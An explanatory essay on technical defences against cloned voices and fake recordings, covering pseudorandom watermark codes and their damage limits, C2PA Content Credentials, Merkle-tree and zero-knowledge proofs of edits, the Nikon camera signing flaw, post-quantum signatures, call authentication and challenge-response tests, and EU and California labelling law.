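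The pattern must survive some damage to the audio, and pseudorandom codes provide this. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced them in 2024. They are error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a decoder can recognise a message despite errors, but their codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. In the simplest design the key is a list of small groups of positions, and every codeword has an even number of ones in each group. A random string passes each of these checks half the time. If each group has *g* positions and damage flips each bit with probability *e*, a damaged codeword passes a check with probability

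½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)^*g*.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups of three positions and the checks are roughly independent. A random string passes about 5,000 checks, give or take 50. A codeword with 10% of its bits flipped passes about 7,560, and one with 25% flipped passes about 5,625, which is still easy to recognise. With 40% flipped, it passes about 5,040, and the decoder can no longer distinguish it from a random string.

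The claim that codewords look random rests on unproved assumptions. Christ and Gunn assume that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, a string of *n* bits is kept secret and many equations are published. Each equation states whether a random selection of those bits has an even or odd sum, but a fixed share of the answers are wrong. The task is to tell these answers from random ones. Christ and Gunn's codes are pseudorandom if this takes more than about 2^√*n* steps. They are also pseudorandom if no polynomial-time program can do it and it is hard to find a small hidden set of rows that cancel out in a large random table of bits.

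Nobody has proved either problem hard, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. A fast enough algorithm would remove the guarantee that outsiders cannot detect the mark, so that guarantee depends on the best known attacks on these problems. The low false-positive rate and the tolerance of errors would remain, because they follow from counting checks and do not depend on what an attacker can compute.

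### How much damage a watermark can survive

The decoder in the example fails as the share of flipped bits approaches one half. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove that this holds for every such scheme. If the operator writes the mark in an alphabet of *q* symbols, no decoder can have a low false-positive rate and also recognise marked strings after an attacker has changed more than a share

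1 − 1/*q*

of the symbols. For bits, *q* is 2 and the limit is one half. The theorem needs no assumption about hardness or about the attacker's tools.

In the proof, the attacker replaces every symbol with one drawn at random. Each new symbol equals the old one with probability 1/*q*, so this changes about 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols. The result is a random string independent of the key. A decoder with a low false-positive rate must classify such a string as unmarked, so it cannot also detect the watermark after this much damage. Allowing more false positives hardly helps, because a decoder that wrongly flags a share *c* of random strings still misses about 1 − *c* of the damaged codewords. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that work at every rate below the limit, so the limit is exact.

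They then showed that an ordinary edit can reach it. A recent watermark for images made by Stable Diffusion hides a pseudorandom codeword in the signs of the random numbers the generator starts from, and the decoder reconstructs those numbers from the finished image. Cropping an image slightly and resizing it flipped about half of the recovered signs, and the decoder consistently failed, although the image looked the same.

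Many speech generators also start from random numbers, so a similar mark is possible for speech. Its decoder would have to reconstruct those numbers after telephone compression or playback, and trimming a clip or changing its speed might damage the mark as much as cropping does in an image. Francati and colleagues tested only images. A generator that draws its symbols from a neural codec with, say, 1,024 entries would have a much higher limit of 99.9%, but an attacker who passes the speech through a different codec may change most of the symbols without changing the words.

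## Signed recordings and authenticated calls

Digital signatures are attached to genuine recordings, unlike watermarks, which are added to synthetic speech. Checking a signature does not depend on how closely synthetic speech resembles human speech, so better speech generators do not weaken this check.

### What a signature proves

The signer first runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of bits. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits. Changing one audio sample by the smallest possible step changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

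The signer then combines the hash with a secret number called the private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. In the RSA scheme, a toy public key might be *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, with *d* = 7 as the private key. If the hash is 5, the signature is the remainder after dividing 5⁷ by 33, which is 14. To check it, the listener's software divides 14³ by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash of the file.

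An attacker who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate *d*, because *e* × *d* must be one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Real keys use an *n* of more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to be able to factor.

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, as long as nobody has broken the hash function or the signature scheme. Adding a new sentence invalidates the signature, and so does a perturbation too quiet to hear. Ordinary compression also invalidates it, because it changes nearly every byte, even though the words stay the same.

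### The C2PA record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes the main standard for signing media. The standard, called Content Credentials, covers images, video, audio and documents. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3 of the specification, and the coalition has since moved to version 2.4.

The record attached to a file is called a manifest. It contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when a device recorded it, which tools edited it and whether AI generated it. One assertion holds the hash of the audio. The manifest also contains a claim, which lists the hashes of the assertions, and the signer signs this claim. Changing any assertion changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash listed in the claim.

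The signer's public key comes with a certificate, a signed statement by a certificate authority that the key belongs to a particular company or device. A higher authority vouches for that authority in the same way, and the chain ends at one that the listener's software already trusts. Websites use the same kind of certificate. The software makes five checks:

1. It hashes the audio, leaving out the bytes that hold the manifest, and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.
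2. It hashes each assertion and compares the results with the claim.
3. It checks the signature on the claim with the signer's public key.
4. It follows the certificate chain to an entry on a trust list.
5. It reads the time-stamp to see whether the certificate was valid when the signer used it.

A separate authority issues the time-stamp by signing the record together with the time. Without the time-stamp, nobody could tell a signature made while the certificate was valid from a later, backdated one. C2PA (2025) describes one trust list for signers and another for time-stamping authorities, both tied to a programme that tests whether products follow the standard. Users and industries can also keep their own lists.

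The signer is usually the maker of the recording device or editing software, not the person who used it. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, lets a named person or organisation add their own signature. The claim in the manifest separates assertions the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, and C2PA attributes only the created assertions to the signer.

### One recording, from a phone to a phone call

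If a journalist records an interview with a minister on a phone that supports the standard, the phone hashes the file, writes a manifest and signs it. A listener who receives the file can verify that a phone of that make signed these bytes no later than the time on the time-stamp.

The journalist then trims the interview to 40 seconds. The new file has a different hash, so the phone's signature no longer matches it. An editing program that supports the standard writes a second manifest, which records the trim and includes the phone's manifest, labeled as that of an "ingredient". The listener can verify that the editing program signed the 40 seconds. The listener can also check the signature on the phone's manifest, but cannot check its hash of the audio, because the ten-minute original is not in the file. When the journalist opened the original, the editing program checked that hash and recorded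 the result, which the listener has to trust.

Compression works the same way if the program that compresses the clip also supports the standard. A program that doesn't may copy the manifest into the new file, where the hash no longer matches, or leave it out. If the journalist later signs the clip again in a program that supports the standard, C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the unrecorded change.

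Next, the journalist uploads the clip to a platform that compresses it again and discards the manifest. The standard's backup for this case is called soft binding. Before publication, the newsroom adds an inaudible watermark containing an identifier, or stores a fingerprint of the sound. Software can use either one to find the manifest in online storage. The recovered manifest's signature is still valid, but its hash does not match the platform's copy. Only the watermark or fingerprint links the two, and neither requires the audio to match exactly. An attacker can remove the watermark, and may be able to copy it onto different speech. If the newsroom has also put the signed file online, a careful listener can play that instead.

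This use of watermarks also conflicts with the one in the previous section, where a mark means that speech is synthetic. Müller and Debus's experiments suggest that a detector trained on marked fakes might flag a newsroom's marked recordings.

If someone plays a signed clip to a friend over the telephone, the friend receives a new stream of compressed sound with no file, hash or manifest. The friend can't verify the clip unless its watermark survives the call and the friend has software that looks for it. The friend's best option is to ask for a link to the signed file.

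### Proving an edit without showing the original

The listener had to trust the editing program because the original was missing. Two cryptographic methods can remove this need.

A phone can sign a recording so that a trimmed excerpt can still be verified. For a 600-second interview, the phone hashes each second separately, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. This structure is a Merkle tree. A journalist can then publish 40 consecutive seconds with at most about 20 hashes from the rest of the tree (640 bytes), and anyone can recompute the final hash and check it against the phone's signature without hearing the other 560 seconds. The phone should mix a random number into each second before hashing it. Otherwise somebody could test guesses about the missing parts, such as whether a given second was silent.

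Compression changes every second, so it needs a stronger tool, a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces a listener that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that there is a recording *x* for which

hash(*x*) = *h* and *y* = *f*(*x*),

where *h* is the hash that the phone signed, *y* is the published clip and *f* is a permitted edit. The listener sees *h*, *y*, *f* and the proof, but not *x*.

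Such proofs take a lot of computation because the software has to convert the whole calculation into equations and prove that they all hold. In a common type of system, SHA-256 needs roughly 27,000 multiplication equations for every 64 bytes. One minute of speech at 16,000 samples per second is 1.92 million bytes, so hashing it alone requires about 800 million equations. Hash functions designed for these proofs need about a hundredth as many, but the phone would have to sign that kind of hash when it made the recording.

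The best cost figures are for photographs. Datta, Chen and Boneh (2024), in *VerITAS*, generated proofs of simple edits to a 90-megabyte image in under an hour, at a computing cost of about $0.54. When the signing device did more of the work in advance, the time and cost fell to under three minutes and $0.03. Checking a proof took less than a second. Ninety megabytes would hold 47 minutes of speech, so hashing should not be the main obstacle for a short clip.

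Proving the edit itself may take more computation. Trimming, changing the volume and applying a fixed filter involve only additions and multiplications by known numbers, which these proof systems handle easily. A speech codec also rounds values and determines how to allocate its bits, and both steps need many more equations. It would take less computation to prove only that the published clip differs from the original by at most a stated amount, and not which codec made it. A small limit would still stop a forger from replacing words, but heavy telephone compression might exceed it.

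A proof that an edit was permitted does not show that the edit was fair. Trimming can remove a question, or a qualification at the end of a sentence, and the proof will still verify.

### From a signed file to a human voice

A valid signature on a recording does not prove that a person said the words, which is usually what a listener wants to know. The simplest attack is to play a fake through a loudspeaker to a phone that signs recordings. The phone accurately records the sound that reaches its microphone, and its signature makes the fake more credible. Playback may also hide traces of synthesis from a detector. A device could check for signs of a loudspeaker before signing, but the detectors that do this are much less reliable with unfamiliar equipment.

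A fault in a signing device can let someone get synthetic material signed without playing it through a loudspeaker. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced an authenticity service that would let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within weeks the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one, would accept a picture from another camera and sign the result. He first did this with a photograph of a screenshot. According to his account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, he then wrote a program that converts any digital image into Nikon's raw format, inserted the data into a file from a second camera, and had the first camera sign it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the camera signed an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a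 pug flying an aeroplane.

Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more cameras from receiving certificates but left existing ones working. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then decided to revoke all of them. Revocation works only if the checking software looks for it. Horshack showed that other checking sites still accepted the forged pictures, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Time-stamps do not help either, because the camera signed the forgeries while its certificate was valid. The signatures cannot distinguish the forgeries from other owners' genuine photographs, so revoking the certificates casts doubt on both.

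The signatures in this case were correct and the cryptography was not broken. The fault was in the camera's rules for what to sign. A sound recorder that let users import or mix in other audio before signing could fail in the same way.

Attackers can also steal keys. In 2011 the software company ElcomSoft extracted the signing key from an earlier Nikon authentication system and used it to sign altered pictures. Anyone who has a device's key can sign any file on an ordinary computer. If every device has its own key, the maker can revoke only the stolen one, but every signed recording can be linked to the device that made it. If many devices share a key, their owners have more privacy, but one theft affects them all.

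A missing record is weak evidence of forgery for a different reason. Let *a* be the share of genuine recordings that still have a valid record when they reach the listener, and suppose that no fake has one. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by

1/(1 − *a*).

If fakes never have a record and 1% of genuine recordings do, a missing record multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 1.01, so the listener learns almost nothing. If 95% of genuine recordings have one, the odds rise by a factor of 20, but when only one recording in 1,000 is fake, about 98% of those without a record are still genuine. Recordings also lose their records in ordinary ways, such as when they are uploaded. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and warns against treating all such media as less trustworthy.

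### How long the signatures will hold

RSA would fail if somebody could factor large numbers quickly, as a sufficiently large quantum computer could. Such a computer could also break elliptic-curve signatures, which many devices use because they are shorter than RSA's. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its plan for replacing these methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026).

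In December, the US National Security Agency disclosed that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, and advised operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their transition immediately (NSA, 2026). The next day, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but saw "no immediate threat", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discovery affects the signatures on recordings. The British timetable still requires the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030.

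NIST (2026) remains confident in its quantum-resistant standards after assessing results from the AI company Anthropic. The results include a quantum attack on the type of mathematical problem behind ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature scheme. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the attack would need vastly more computation to break ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve. It recommends choosing the highest available security level and combining two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

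Content Credentials do not yet use quantum-resistant signatures. C2PA plans to add one such scheme, ML-DSA, once common cryptographic software has stable support for it. Recording devices may be slow to follow, because makers often build keys and the code that checks them into the hardware. The NSA warns that such components can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. About 70% of British internet traffic already has quantum-resistant encryption, but this protects data in transit, not the signature on a stored recording.

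Once a forger can break a signature scheme, the signature on an old recording no longer proves anything by itself, since the forger could create a new one and backdate it to 2026. A time-stamp protects the recording only if the time-stamping authority's own signature is still secure. An archive can preserve the evidence by having an authority time-stamp its signed recordings again with a quantum-resistant method before the old one is broken.

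### Live calls

A live call has no finished file to sign, but telephone companies in the United States and some other countries sign calls under the STIR/SHAKEN standards. The caller's company creates and signs a short message containing the calling number, the number called and the time. The receiving company checks the signature and may show the customer that the number is verified. The message also includes a grade. An A means the caller's company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number, a B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means it passed the call on from elsewhere.

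The signature covers only the number, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get an A and then speak in a cloned voice. The grade can also be wrong. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The calls displayed the number of a local Democratic politician, and the telephone company Lingo Telecom had signed them with an A. The company later agreed to pay the US Federal Communications Commission $1 million. Older parts of the telephone network also drop the signature, and calls made entirely within an app such as WhatsApp do not use the system.

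A bank that calls back does not need to determine who placed the first call. It hangs up and dials a number it already has on file, not one supplied in the suspicious call or message, so a fraudster must also control that line. Some fraudsters can do this by persuading a telephone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card or by setting up call forwarding. At Fideuram, a call to the law firm's usual number would probably have exposed the false lawyer.

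A shared secret is another test that does not depend on the voice. If a bank asks for a four-digit code and allows three attempts, a guesser has a 0.03% chance of getting into one account and about a 3% chance of getting into at least one of 100. But a fraudster who hears the code once can reuse it, and a fraudster can also phone the real customer while on the line with the bank, ask for the code and pass it on.

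To prevent a signature from being reused, the bank sends the customer's phone a random number with the payee and the amount, and the phone signs all three after the customer approves. A copied signature fails for any other payee or amount, and fails next time because the random number is new. The signature proves that the customer's phone approved this payment, whatever anyone heard on the call. That alone would not have stopped the Fideuram fraud, because the chairman was genuine and had been deceived. The group's chief executive and the lawyer, who had supposedly given their approval, would have had to sign too.

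In a challenge-response test, the caller has to do something that a live voice converter handles badly, such as humming a tune, whispering or clapping while speaking. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) reported detection accuracy of 91% to 100%, depending on the challenge, compared with 71% without one. In a larger test, *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024), 100 people recorded 20 types of challenge, from which the researchers made 1.6 million fakes. On a difficult, balanced subset, people judged 72.6% of clips correctly, people who received the machine's warnings 84.5%, and the machine alone 87.7%.

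These error rates are too high for screening every call. If the machine were wrong equally often about genuine and synthetic callers, it would flag about 123,000 genuine calls among the bank's million. The tests suit calls that already look suspicious. They were also run on voice generators from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may hum and whisper convincingly. A fraudster could turn off the voice converter and hum in person, so the test must also check that the response matches the voice of the person the caller claims to be, which is difficult to do with a hum.

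### Adoption and the law

C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. This count does not measure *a*, the share of genuine recordings that reach listeners with a valid record. Version 2.3 of the standard extended signing to live video for broadcasting and streaming, but it does not authenticate ordinary telephone calls.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains the main European duties to mark and disclose AI-generated content. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, reports that these duties bind both the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them from 2 August 2026. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable,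 as far as technically feasible. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

A voluntary code of practice covers how providers can meet the marking duty. According to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic signed the code and began marking the output of its model Claude worldwide. The Act exempts free, open-source systems from many of its other rules but not from this duty. Users of these systems can still switch off the mark.

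California's AI Transparency Act has similar aims. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce, and to offer the public a free tool that detects it. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. The fine is $5,000 per violation per day.

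Amendments passed in 2025 extend the Act to genuine recordings. From 1 January 2027, large platforms may not, as far as technically feasible, knowingly remove provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and must let users inspect it. In the interview example, the platform could not legally discard the manifest, but compressing the clip would still break the match with its hash. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California must let users include a hidden disclosure of the device and the time of recording, and switch it on by default.
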